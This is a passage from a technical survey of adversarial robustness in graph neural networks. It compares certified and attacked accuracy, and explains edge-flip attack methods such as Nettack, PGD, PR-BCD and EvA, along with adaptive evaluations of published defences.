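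The column for random deletions measures the effect of accidental rather than worst-case damage. On PubMed, a random deletion lowers accuracy by 0.9 points and the worst deletion lowers it by 8.1. On Cora, the figures are 2.5 and 10.3.

Average-case robustness replaces the minimum over the admissible set with a mean. The mean is never lower than robust accuracy, so it is also an upper bound, but it can be very loose. Suppose the target in the greedy example has 1,000 possible new neighbours, each with a score of −2. With a budget of two flips there are 502,504 admissible graphs, and the classifier is wrong on exactly one of them, the graph in which the target loses both original neighbours. The classifier is correct on 99.9998% of the set, yet its prediction is not robust. A test on 1,000 random graphs from the set would have about a 0.2% chance of finding the error.

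Carlini and colleagues give the more extreme example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure, however, may find it quickly.

A bound on a model's average risk does not bound its worst case, although some researchers have claimed that it does for graphs. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, define risk as the expected change in a model's output over a neighbourhood of the input graph. They argue that a bound on this average also bounds the worst case, because the worst-case graphs are a subset of the neighbourhood and the risk over a subset cannot be greater than the risk over the whole. This is true of a maximum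 but not of a mean. In the example above, the average error is 0.0002% over the whole set and 100% over the subset that contains only the damaging graph. Abbahaddou (2025) makes the same claim for a similar measure in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, with the same argument that the neighbourhood includes the worst cases.

Ennadir and colleagues also derive a bound on how much their network's output can change when the edges change. The mistake doesn't affect this bound, because its proof treats each perturbed graph separately and so doesn't need the faulty step. The bound still doesn't certify a label, because the change it allows in the output may be large enough to alter the predicted class.

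Average-case measures are reasonable for some uses. Abbahaddou objects that worst-case tests ignore how likely different attacks are. If citations go missing by accident, a library may want to know the average damage. That average is less useful to a bank facing a fraudster, who will not choose payments at random.

### When the bounds do not fit together

The proof assumes that the certificate and the attack are evaluated on the same classifier, test cases and admissible set. Published results often differ in one of these, in which case certified accuracy can exceed accuracy under attack even if both are correct.

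**Budgets.** The admissible sets don't have to be identical, but they have to nest in the right order. Let Φ_atk be the set from which the attack chooses its graphs and Φ_cert the set that the certificate covers. The two results bound robust accuracy over Φ if

$$\Phi_{\text{atk}} \subseteq \Phi \subseteq \Phi_{\text{cert}}$$

An attack that only deletes edges therefore gives an upper bound for an attacker who can also add them, and a certificate for five flips gives a lower bound for a budget of three. The reverse inferences are invalid. In the greedy example, the prediction is provably robust at a budget of one even though an attack breaks it at a budget of two. Similarly, Dai and colleagues report that accuracy on the citation networks would fall to 60% or lower if the attacker could change two edges, which does not contradict the higher figures for one deletion. Carlini and colleagues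 consider attacks outside a defence's stated threat model useful research, but they do not count them as breaking the defence.

Fractional edges raise the same problem. In one common type of attack, the search gives each possible flip a weight between 0 and 1 and keeps to the budget only on average. Mujkanovic and colleagues then draw several graphs with whole edges and keep the most damaging one that respects the budget, which makes the result a valid bound. By contrast, the original evaluation of SVD-GCN used an attack whose output was a matrix full of fractional entries. Accuracy on such a matrix is not an upper bound for an attacker who can only add or delete whole edges.

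An attacker may search for perturbations on any model, but the final test has to use the model being evaluated. A perturbation found on a surrogate model still gives a valid upper bound on worst-case accuracy, though often a loose one. Mujkanovic and colleagues remove some parts of a defence, such as a filter that blocks useful gradients, during the search and restore the whole defence before they measure accuracy.

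Randomised smoothing gives certificates for a new classifier, which takes a vote over the original network's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input. Ennadir and colleagues propose NoisyGNN, a defence that adds random noise to a network's internal representations. They report the network's accuracy under attack, along with certificates obtained by smoothing it. Because the certificates apply to the vote rather than to the network that was attacked, the two sets of figures do not bound the same quantity. One of the attacks, Metattack, was also designed for poisoning, whereas the certificates cover changes made after training.

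NoisyGNN also adds noise when it makes predictions, so the same graph can produce different labels on different runs. Suppose a randomised classifier is correct with probability 90% on every admissible graph. An attacker who tries 20 graphs, once each, has an 88% chance of seeing at least one error. If the evaluator counts that error as a successful attack, accuracy under attack appears to be about 12%, although new runs on the selected graph would be correct 90% of the time.

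The evaluator should therefore run the classifier again on the final graph with fresh noise, preferably many times. The definition of a correct prediction also has to be the same on both sides, because using the most likely label can give a quite different figure from using the probability of a correct label. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep the random draw secret if the attacker knows the distribution it comes from, so an attack that depends on seeing the draw in advance requires more knowledge than this.

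Certificates can be random too. A smoothing certificate usually relies on a sample of votes, so the lower bound it gives may be wrong with a small, known probability. Liu and colleagues therefore do not consider such guarantees directly comparable with deterministic ones.

**Separate and shared graphs.** When one graph has to cause all the errors, as in a global attack, the relevant quantity is

$$R_{\text{shared}} = \min_{\tilde G\in\Phi(G)} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[m_i(\tilde G) > 0\big] \;\ge\; R$$

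A certificate for each node and an attack with a single graph still fit together, because

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le R \le R_{\text{shared}} \le \text{accuracy under a global attack}$$

But part of the gap may then be impossible to close. With the four accounts from earlier and one flip, R is 50% and R_shared is 75%, so even a perfect certificate for each account and a perfect global attack would differ by 25 points.

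Schuchardt and colleagues' collective certificates give lower bounds on R_shared that can be far higher than those from certifying each node separately. For a GCN on Citeseer, certifying the predictions together raised the average number of feature deletions covered from about 7 to 352, without changing the network or the underlying single-node certificates. It is a mistake to compare a collective certificate with attacks on one node at a time. For the four accounts, a collective certificate could correctly guarantee 75% accuracy even though separate attacks would leave accuracy at 50%.

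Certificates usually guarantee that a prediction stays the same, whether or not it was right. Schuchardt and colleagues report the certified ratio, which is the share of all predictions that have this guarantee. In the example with 100 nodes, the certificate might also cover eight of the 15 nodes that the model misclassified before the attack. The certified ratio would then be 48%, but certified accuracy would still be 40%. Only certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

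When all these conditions match, the inequality is a useful check on the software. If an admissible attack succeeds on a node that has a deterministic certificate, either the attack program or the certification program has a bug, even if the overall accuracies look plausible.

### Combining several attacks

Because robust accuracy treats each node separately, an evaluator can run several attacks and keep the worst result for each node. Let a_ij be 1 if node i is still correct after attack j. Then

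$$R \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_j a_{ij} \;\le\; \min_j \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_{ij}$$

The middle expression counts a node only if it survives every attack, so it is at least as tight as the bound from the strongest single attack. Suppose a second attack on the 100 nodes breaks 28, including 18 that the original attack also breaks. Alone, it is the weaker attack, leaving accuracy at 57% rather than 55%. But together the two attacks break 40 nodes, which lowers the upper bound to 45% and places robust accuracy between 40% and 45%. A weaker attack can therefore still be worth running if it breaks different nodes.

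The results should also include the clean graph. An attack on many nodes may accidentally correct a wrong prediction for one of them, but that node is still not robust, because the attacker could have left the graph unchanged.

A node must survive every attack to count towards accuracy under attack, whereas one valid certificate is enough to certify it. When several randomised certificates are combined, however, their small error probabilities add up.

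Keeping the worst result for each node does not give a bound on R_shared, because the errors may come from different graphs. The evaluator has to keep the single graph that does the most damage instead. Mujkanovic and colleagues do this for their global attacks at every budget, and they include graphs found at lower budgets, so the resulting curve, which they call an envelope, never rises as the budget grows. The true worst-case accuracy never rises either, since an attacker with a larger budget can leave part of it unused.

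### The smallest number of edges

Instead of fixing a budget, an evaluator can ask how many flips it takes to cause an error. Carlini and colleagues list this minimum distance as another common definition of robustness. For a graph it is

$$k_i^* = \min\big\{\text{number of flips in } \tilde G \;:\; m_i(\tilde G) \le 0\big\}$$

where the minimum is over all the graphs that the other limits of the threat model allow. Any successful attack with k flips proves that k_i* is at most k. A certificate for a budget of r proves that it is at least r + 1. The smallest successful attack is therefore an upper bound on the number of edges needed, and a stronger search can only lower it.

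In the greedy example, a third flip deletes the remaining original neighbour and lowers the average to −1.5, so three flips are enough. The list of all single flips shows that one is not enough. Deleting both original neighbours works with two flips, so the minimum is two. The greedy attack therefore overestimates the number of flips needed, even though it reaches the true worst case of −1.5 at a budget of three.

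Robust accuracy at budget B is the share of nodes with k_i* > B, so these minimum distances also determine robust accuracy at every budget. If we record the fewest flips with which an attack broke each node, a single set of results gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget.

The average number of flips over successful attacks may not be an upper bound on the true average, because it omits the nodes the attack failed to break. Suppose one node needs one flip and another needs ten, and the attack breaks only the first. The average over successful attacks is one flip, but the true average is 5.5. A median over all nodes avoids this problem if the attack breaks more than half of them, since the evaluator can treat each unbroken node as needing more flips than any broken one.

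## How attacks search for the most damaging edges

Finding the worst graph in the admissible set is an optimisation problem. Let P mark the pairs of nodes to flip, A ⊕ P be the adjacency matrix after those flips, and Δ be the budget. A test-time attacker with a global budget wants

$$\max_{P}\; L\big(f_\theta(A \oplus P,\, X)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{ij}\in\{0,1\},\;\; \sum_{i<j}P_{ij}\le\Delta$$

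where L is the number of errors or some loss that stands in for it. There are far too many choices of P to try them all, so every practical attack approximates something: the network, the loss, the edges themselves or the set of flips it considers. Each approximation can make the search miss a damaging graph, which leaves the upper bound on robust accuracy too high.

The best-known methods date from 2018 to 2021. Their results are now mostly of historical interest as bounds on worst-case robustness, because EvA, a search method presented at a 2026 conference, found much more damaging graphs for the same kinds of network.

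### Nettack's greedy search on a linear model

Nettack approximates the network. It attacks the linear surrogate described earlier, whose class scores are Â²XW, and measures how close a target node v is to an error with

$$L_s = \max_{c\neq y}\,[\hat A^2XW]_{vc} - [\hat A^2XW]_{vy}$$

This is the surrogate's margin with its sign reversed, so a positive value means an error. The search has four steps:

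1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and fix W.
2. List every flip that touches an attacker node and passes the degree test.
3. Compute the exact value of L_s after each of these flips.
4. Make the flip with the highest value, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 3 is fast because a flip leaves XW unchanged. Only the target's row of Â² matters, and most of that row is zero because a two-layer network only uses nodes within two steps of the target. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of the row in constant time, so the program doesn't have to multiply the matrices again. The attack can score changes to node features in the same way. When it could change both edges and features, about three changes on average were enough to mislead the surrogate on Cora-ML.

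Nettack can miss the most damaging edge flips for two reasons. First, it never revises a flip, so it can fail as the greedy attack did in the previous section, which missed the pair of deletions that would have succeeded. Second, the best flip against the surrogate may not be the best against the network under attack, which, unlike the surrogate, has a non-linear function between its layers.

Geisler and colleagues measured how much such shortcuts together weaken an attack by testing SGA, a faster attack that uses the same kind of surrogate and considers only a small subgraph around the target. On Cora-ML, with a budget equal to the target's degree, SGA misled a fixed GCN on 82% of targets, while a direct attack using the GCN's own gradients succeeded on 96%. With half that budget, the figures were 51% and 65%. At the smaller budget, the gap was also 14 points when the victim was itself a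 linear network, so the surrogate was not the only cause. Geisler and colleagues suspect that restricting the search to a subgraph weakens SGA.

Nettack's main results come from retrained networks, so they don't bound the robust accuracy of a fixed model. However, Zügner and colleagues' direct attacks on fixed parameters also succeeded on most targets.

### What a gradient predicts about a whole edge

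A cheaper method is to treat each entry of A as a continuous number and differentiate the loss with respect to it. A single backward pass through the network then gives an estimate for every possible flip:

$$L(A\oplus e_{ij}) - L(A) \;\approx\; (1-2A_{ij})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

The factor in brackets is 1 for an addition and −1 for a deletion. In an undirected graph, the derivative must include both copies of the entry. A single-step attack makes the Δ flips with the highest estimates. A greedy gradient attack makes one or a few flips, then recalculates the estimates.

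The estimate describes an infinitesimal change, while the attacker has to add or delete a whole edge. The previous section's example shows the difference. The target has a score of −1, its two neighbours have +4 each, and it can gain others with −2. The average starts at 2.33.

| First flip | Average the gradient predicts | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Add a neighbour | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Delete a neighbour | 1.78 | 1.50 |

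The gradient overstates the effect of the addition because it doesn't account for how the new neighbour dilutes its own effect by enlarging the group. It understates the effect of the deletion, since removing a neighbour shrinks the group and so amplifies the change. A single-step attack with a budget of two therefore adds two neighbours and reaches an average of 0.6. Recalculating the gradient after the first flip doesn't help, because a second addition still scores higher than the deletion. The greedy attack with exact scores did slightly better, at 0.33, but the worst case is −1.

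The gradient at least has the right sign in this example, but in trained networks it often doesn't. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against actual changes in loss and found flips for which the two had opposite signs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found such flips for every node they examined in Cora-ML. They also found pairs of flips that change the loss in one direction when made separately and in the other direction when made together. Scoring flips one at a time can't identify such pairs, even if every score is exact.

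In early comparisons, Nettack did more damage than single-step gradient attacks. On PolBlogs, after retraining, 6% of targets were still classified correctly under Nettack, compared with 41% under the gradient attack. Adding random edges to nodes of other classes was more effective than the gradient attack, leaving 36% correct. On Cora-ML, Nettack and the gradient attack differed by only two percentage points.

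The choice of method matters less when the attacker makes a single flip against a fixed model. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, a flip chosen on a surrogate misled a GCN on 27.9% of the Cora targets with FGA, a gradient attack, 29.6% with Nettack, and about 32% with PR-BCD, the best method, which is described below. A naive attack that picked edges from degrees and features alone managed 13.2%. Against the defence GNNGuard, however, the naive attack came within about two percentage points of the best one, and on Citeseer it tied for first with 4.7%. Sophisticated searches on a surrogate gained almost nothing over the naive attack against GNNGuard, so their low success rates are weak evidence that GNNGuard is robust.

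### Fractional edges and projected gradient descent

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lets the search use fractions of an edge. Each possible flip gets a weight p between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair as it is and 1 flips it. The attack then uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats two operations. It moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most increases the attack loss, and then it projects them back to the nearest point that respects the budget. If the weights add up to more than Δ, the projection subtracts the same number μ from each and cuts off the result at 0 and 1:

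$$p_i \leftarrow \min\big(1,\,\max(0,\;p_i-\mu)\big), \qquad \text{with } \mu \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i p_i = \Delta$$

Suppose the budget is two flips and a gradient step has produced the weights 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Subtracting 0.25 from each and limiting the results to between 0 and 1 gives 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to the budget of two.

Finally, the attack treats each weight as the probability of a flip, samples several graphs in which each edge is either present or absent, and keeps the most damaging one within the budget.

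PGD can reverse an earlier choice, which a greedy attack can't. In the averaging example, the gradient is at first larger for additions, so the new neighbours soon use up the whole budget and the average falls to 0.6. At that point, the gradient is 0.68 for a deletion and 0.52 for an addition, so each later step moves weight from the additions to the deletions. PGD ends at the worst graph for this example, where both deletions have a weight of 1 and the average is −1.

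Gradient search over fractional edge flips is not generally guaranteed to find the most damaging edges. The loss of a trained network has many local optima, and small steps can end in a poor one. Converting the fractional flips to whole ones can also undo part of the damage. For example, if ten flips each have a weight of 0.2 and are sampled independently with that probability, they use a budget of two on average, but about 32% of draws contain three or more flips and exceed it. The draws within budget may do much less harm than the fractional graph did, because each contains at most two whole flips instead of a fifth of all ten.

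According to *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024), gradient methods on fractional edges are much better than greedy search. Geisler and colleagues' results for attacks on a whole test set are mixed. They chose edge flips against an ordinary GCN on Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges. A greedy gradient attack lowered the GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.1%, while PGD lowered it to 66.2%. When they applied the same flips to SVD-GCN, PGD was stronger, leaving accuracy at 71.9%, compared with 75.1% for the greedy attack.

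### PR-BCD and the memory problem

PGD stores a weight and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so an attack on PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, takes around 20 GB of memory. For Ogbn-Arxiv (the arXiv citation graph from the section on budgets), the full adjacency matrix alone would take 115 GB, and for a graph of 2.4 million products it would take 24 TB.

Geisler and colleagues' projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) avoids this by working on a small random block of pairs at a time:

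1. Draw b pairs of nodes at random and give each a weight of zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these weights and project them onto the budget, as in PGD.
3. Keep the pairs with positive weights and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half have positive weights, replace the half with the lowest weights.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the remaining weights with smaller steps.
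5. Take the weights from the round with the highest loss and draw whole edges from them.

The memory the attack needs beyond the network's own depends on b instead of the square of the number of nodes. Training a GCN on Ogbn-Arxiv and attacking it took less than two minutes in total. Using blocks made little difference on small graphs. On Cora-ML, PR-BCD left the GCN's accuracy at 64.5%, slightly below the 66.2% under PGD. On the graph of products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores edges. The paper also includes GR-BCD, a greedy version that flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block. It was the strongest of the four attacks on the Cora-ML GCN, reducing accuracy to 62.2%.

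The drawback is that on large graphs the search never evaluates most of the node pairs. Ogbn-Arxiv has about 14 billion pairs. With a block of 3 million, 500 rounds could cover at most about a tenth of them, even if every round used a new block. The search may also drop a flip that seems useless at first before adding the second flip that would make it useful. Geisler and colleagues state that their attacks are not guaranteed to come close to the optimum.

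### Why the loss matters

Accuracy changes only when a node's margin crosses zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient attacks therefore need a smooth loss instead. The usual choice was the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This works well for a single target, because any increase in the loss means a lower probability for the correct class. When many nodes share a budget, cross-entropy can lead the attack to target the wrong nodes.

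With two classes and a margin m between the raw scores, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose one node has a margin of −3 and another 0.5, and the attacker can lower either margin by 1. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would lower the first, which raises the total loss by 0.97 but causes no new error, since the classifier was already wrong. Lowering the second would raise the loss by only 0.50, but it would change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

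Geisler and colleagues found this in practice. On PubMed, with a budget of 1% of the edges, the attack spent much of its budget on nodes that were already misclassified. On large graphs, the loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same. They propose the tanh-margin loss instead:

$$L_{\tanh} = \tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq y} z_c - z_y\Big) = \tanh(-m)$$

The function tanh rises steeply near zero and flattens towards −1 and 1. In the example, the flip at the hopeless node now adds only 0.004 to the loss, while the flip that causes an error adds 0.92. The table compares the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the margin. A larger number means the attack gives more weight to that node.

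| Loss | Margin −3 | Margin −0.5 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Tanh-margin | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on image classifiers, excludes nodes once they are misclassified. But it gives equal weight to all correctly classified nodes, so an attack may use up its budget on nodes the model classifies confidently without changing any predictions. Masked cross-entropy, also from Geisler and colleagues, includes only correctly classified nodes and gives the most weight to those closest to being misclassified. In a greedy gradient attack on PubMed, it lowered accuracy about twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy did.

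Masked cross-entropy hardly helped PGD, though. Once a node is misclassified, its gradient vanishes, but the projection keeps reducing the weights of the flips that caused the error. The node can then become correctly classified again, and the search goes back and forth. The tanh-margin loss still has a large gradient when the margin is just below zero, so the attack pushes the node well past the decision boundary before focusing on others.

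Geisler and colleagues also prove that a greedy attack with a suitable loss is optimal if the attacked nodes have separate receptive fields and the number of edge flips needed to misclassify a node depends only on its margin. Masked cross-entropy is a suitable loss when there are two classes. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real graph, where one edge can affect many nodes, and a node with a large margin and two neighbours may take fewer flips to misclassify than a node with a small margin and fifty neighbours.

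### Large changes that cause few errors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, replace the loss with a quantity that needs no labels at all. Their attack, Prob-PGD, tries to change the network's internal representations as much as possible. If g(A) is the matrix that combines neighbours' features, such as Â in a GCN, the expected change over random features is

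$$\mathbb E\,\big\|\big(g(A)-g(\tilde A)\big)\,x\big\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big(E K E^\top\big), \qquad E = g(A)-g(\tilde A),\quad K=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$$

where x holds the values of one feature at all the nodes. The matrix K records how strongly these values vary together from node to node. Prob-PGD estimates K from the data and maximises the expression with PGD. It doesn't need the trained weights either, so the same perturbation can serve against several networks.

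The method can be effective on small graphs. On the molecules in MUTAG, changing 5% of the edges lowered a fixed GCN's accuracy from 70.0% to 42.9%, while random changes raised it to 73.2%. But on Cora, 1,000 flips lowered a GCN's accuracy only from 80.1% to 77.9%, and random flips lowered it to 78.3%. Erdogan and colleagues' evasion attack needed only about 270 flips to lower a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 41%.

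An attack can change a model's representations a lot without changing its predictions. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GIN, a network that adds up the neighbours' representations, on MUTAG. Prob-PGD changed the network's representations more than three times as much as random flips did, but left accuracy higher on average, at 76.6% compared with 70.5%. They did not compare Prob-PGD with PR-BCD or other attacks that use a loss on the labels, saying that their goal was independent of any task. Prob-PGD's results on Cora give only a very loose bound on robust accuracy.

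### EvA's search over whole edges

EvA, short for evolutionary attack, keeps a large collection of candidate perturbations, tests each one on the actual network and recombines the best. It uses neither gradients nor fractional edges. Dai and colleagues tried a similar genetic search in 2018, but later gradient attacks outperformed it. To build EvA, Akhondzadeh and colleagues redesigned most of the search's parts.

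**Encoding.** EvA numbers all the pairs of nodes from 1 to n(n − 1)/2 and stores each candidate as a list of δ numbers, where δ is the budget. Cora-ML has 3.9 million pairs, but a candidate with a budget of 150 flips is a list of just 150 numbers. The format also enforces the global budget, since a list can't contain more than δ flips. (If a number appears twice, the candidate has fewer.)

In EvA, a candidate's fitness is how far it lowers accuracy on the attacked nodes. Because EvA only compares candidates, it can use accuracy directly and needs no smooth loss. To save time, it combines many perturbed graphs into one large graph, with no edges between the candidates' graphs, and runs the network on all of them at once.

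**Selection and crossover.** To choose a parent, EvA draws two candidates at random and takes the fitter one. It then cuts two parents' lists at the same places and joins pieces from each parent in turn. With one cut in the middle, the parents (12, 40, 77, 95) and (8, 33, 61, 30) produce (12, 40, 61, 30).

Crossover can find combinations that a greedy search misses. In the averaging example with 1,000 possible new neighbours and a budget of two, about four of 1,024 random candidates would contain a deletion. A candidate with one deletion and one addition has an average of 0.33, which beats the 0.6 of two additions, so it tends to become a parent. If one parent deletes the first neighbour and the other deletes the second, crossover can put the two deletions together and reach the worst case. (This uses the margin as the fitness. Accuracy would not distinguish 0.33 from 0.6, because the prediction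 is correct in both cases.)

**Targeted mutation.** After crossover, each number in a candidate's list has a small chance of being replaced, 1% in most of the experiments. EvA requires at least one end of each new flip to be an attacked node, because most pairs of nodes in the graph are too far from the attacked nodes to matter. The same rule applies to the initial candidates. The adaptive version also stops choosing attacked nodes that the candidate already causes the network to misclassify, although they can still be the other end of a flip.

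On a large graph, EvA uses divide and conquer. It splits the attacked nodes into groups and attacks the groups one after another, starting each search from the graph that the previous one left. Each group gets a share of the budget in proportion to its edges. With M possible flips and two groups with budgets δ₁ and δ₂, this reduces the number of candidate lists from M^(δ₁+δ₂) to M^δ₁ + M^δ₂. For 100 possible flips and two flips per group, that is 20,000 lists instead of 100 million. However, the search can't move budget between groups or plan flips jointly across them. EvA finally tests the complete perturbed graph on all the attacked nodes, so the resulting accuracy is a valid bound.

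A typical run tested 1,024 candidates in each of 500 generations, or about half a million queries to the network. That covers a tiny part of the admissible set, but it is far more queries than many outside attackers could make unnoticed. A model's owner can run the network freely, so the number of queries only affects how much computation the search needs.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested EvA's main changes to a basic genetic search on Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges touching the attacked nodes. The basic search lowered the GCN's accuracy from 81.1% to 76.9%. Accuracy fell to 68.8% with adaptive mutation alone, to 48.3% when only the fitness was changed to accuracy, and to 42.0% with both changes. Most of the improvement therefore came from using accuracy as the fitness. But the loss can't explain all of EvA's advantage over PR-BCD, which already used the tanh-margin loss. Akhondzadeh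 and colleagues suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima.

### How far EvA lowers the bound

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report an average extra drop of about 11% over the best earlier attack. This appears to mean percentage points, since the six differences in the table for a GCN on Cora-ML average 10.5 points.

| Budget | Accuracy under PR-BCD | Accuracy under EvA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
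| 1% | 76.4% | 74.8% | 1.6 |
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% | 4.2 |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 16.5 |
| 15% | 52.7% | 37.7% | 15.0 |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% | 11.8 |

At a budget of 10%, the extra 16.5 points of error that EvA found were already possible before it appeared, but PR-BCD had failed to find them. The GCN's true robust accuracy may be lower than 42.0%, because EvA kept finding more damaging graphs when Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave it more candidates or more generations. PR-BCD barely improved with larger blocks or more steps.

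The size of the correction also depends on the network. With a 15% budget on Cora-ML, a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, had an accuracy of 39.9% under PR-BCD but only 9.4% under EvA. Its gap behind the GCN grew from 13 points under PR-BCD to 28 under EvA.

Both attacks used most of their budget on nodes with few neighbours, but EvA used more of its budget on nodes with many neighbours or large margins than the other attack did. A rule that always attacks the nodes closest to being misclassified would have skipped some of these.

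On Ogbn-Arxiv, the main obstacle was the size of the search space. Dai and colleagues' method originally ran out of memory on this graph, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran it with their own encoding. The table shows how far each genetic search lowered the GCN's accuracy from its clean value of 70.5%.

| Search | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older genetic attack with the new encoding | 69.8% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
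| EvA | 66.9% | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| EvA with divide and conquer | 61.1% | 51.6% | 47.6% |

At a 10% budget, the older attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by less than three points, so an evaluator who ran only that attack might have concluded that the GCN was nearly immune. Without divide and conquer, which splits the attacked nodes into groups, EvA was slightly weaker than PR-BCD at a 1% budget, leaving accuracy at 66.9% rather than 66.3%. Divide and conquer also made PR-BCD considerably stronger, though still weaker than EvA with the same division. The technique made no useful difference on Cora-ML, where the search space is much smaller.

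Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested a more restricted attacker on Ogbn-Arxiv. This attacker controls 1,000 random nodes, like someone who has bought accounts on a social network, and tries to cause errors on 1,500 others. At a 1% budget, accuracy was 59.3% under EvA and 64.9% under PR-BCD. At 5%, the difference was less than one percentage point.

When an attack targets a single node, accuracy is either 0 or 1, so it can't distinguish between failed candidates. EvA therefore uses the tanh-margin loss as its fitness. On Cora-ML, with up to ten flips for each target, PR-BCD failed to mislead the GCN on 16 nodes and EvA failed on two. At least 14 of the nodes that seemed robust under PR-BCD could therefore be misled by a different attack.

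PR-BCD did better than EvA when the attacker could flip only one edge. Akhondzadeh and colleagues say this is because a greedy approach can find the optimum for budgets of up to two, but the averaging example is a counterexample at a budget of two. At a budget of one, an evaluator can often try every flip instead of using either attack.

EvA is also sometimes weaker than a gradient attack under local limits. Its local version ranks flips by how often they appear among the current candidates and drops those that would break a limit. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe it as consistently better than LR-BCD, the version of PR-BCD with local limits, and their results for a GCN on Cora-ML support this. At a 10% budget, EvA lowered accuracy to 56.1%, compared with 64.4% for LR-BCD. But on PubMed, LR-BCD was the stronger attack from a 10% budget upwards. At 20%, it lowered accuracy to 54.1%, compared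 with 60.5% for EvA. The tightest available bound on PubMed at these budgets still comes from a gradient attack, so it is worth running both.

EvA needs only a score for each candidate, so it can also optimize for goals that have no useful gradient, such as reducing the share of certified predictions.

Later work has extended evolutionary search to other threat models. *GraphTextack* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) uses it to inject new nodes, with both edges and text, into graphs whose classifiers draw on language models. *SOPA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for poisoning. Neither attack lowers EvA's bounds, because those bounds apply to edge flips against a fixed model, whereas GraphTextack adds nodes and SOPA changes the parameters the model learns. Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, from May 2026, compares seven attacks, including Nettack, PGD and PR-BCD, but not EvA, so its success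 rates can't show whether any of the seven would find errors that EvA misses.

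## How the choice of test changes the measured robustness

EvA lowered the bounds for ordinary networks, where nothing obstructs the attacker's search. Defended networks are harder to test, because a defence may block an attack's usual search method even though damaging graphs still exist. The designer of an adaptive attack knows the model, its parameters and every part of the defence, and adjusts the search to them. A non-adaptive attack ignores the defence, typically by choosing edge flips on an ordinary GCN and applying them to the defended network. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost every paper proposing a robust GNN had relied on non-adaptive attacks, and that the results were far too optimistic.

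### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues grouped 49 published defences by how they work and chose seven to attack, usually the most cited of their kind. They chose before running any experiments, so they could not favour defences that were easy to break. They tuned each defence to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, since many did badly with their original settings.

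| Defence | What it does | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes whose features hardly overlap | Use only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Simplifies the adjacency matrix | Estimate how much of each new edge survives |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph during training | For poisoning, attack several copies trained with different random seeds |
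| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the features | None needed against a fixed network |
| GNNGuard | Removes or weakens edges between dissimilar nodes | Let gradients through the filter |
| RGCN | Represents nodes by distributions and plays down uncertain features | None needed against a fixed network |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median | Compute gradients for nodes that are not yet neighbours |

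In Mujkanovic and colleagues' main evasion test, one perturbed graph had to cause errors across the test set, with a budget of 5% of all edges, or 253 flips in their 2,485-node version of Cora-ML. Every defence was less accurate under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones, and several did worse than an undefended GCN. They report that SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 24% under one kind of global attack and 9% under the other, and the order of their charts suggests that 9% is the evasion result.

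To compare defences across budgets, they measure the area between two lines. One is c(b), the accuracy under the strongest attack at budget b. The other is a_MLP, the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, which no edge flip can lower:

$$\text{score} \;\propto\; \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

The integral stops at b₀, the budget at which the two lines meet. For attacks on single nodes, the score is the whole area under the accuracy curve. Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average.

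Suppose a network that ignores edges is 60% accurate, and a non-adaptive attack lowers a defended network's accuracy in a straight line from 84% to 60% at a budget of 10%. An adaptive attack that lowered it in a straight line to 60% at a budget of 6% would cut the robustness score by 40%. At a budget of 5%, accuracy would be 64% instead of 72%, a difference of 8 percentage points, not 40.

Over the full range of budgets, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN against global attacks, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers reported. GRAND was robust on Citeseer but less so on Cora-ML.

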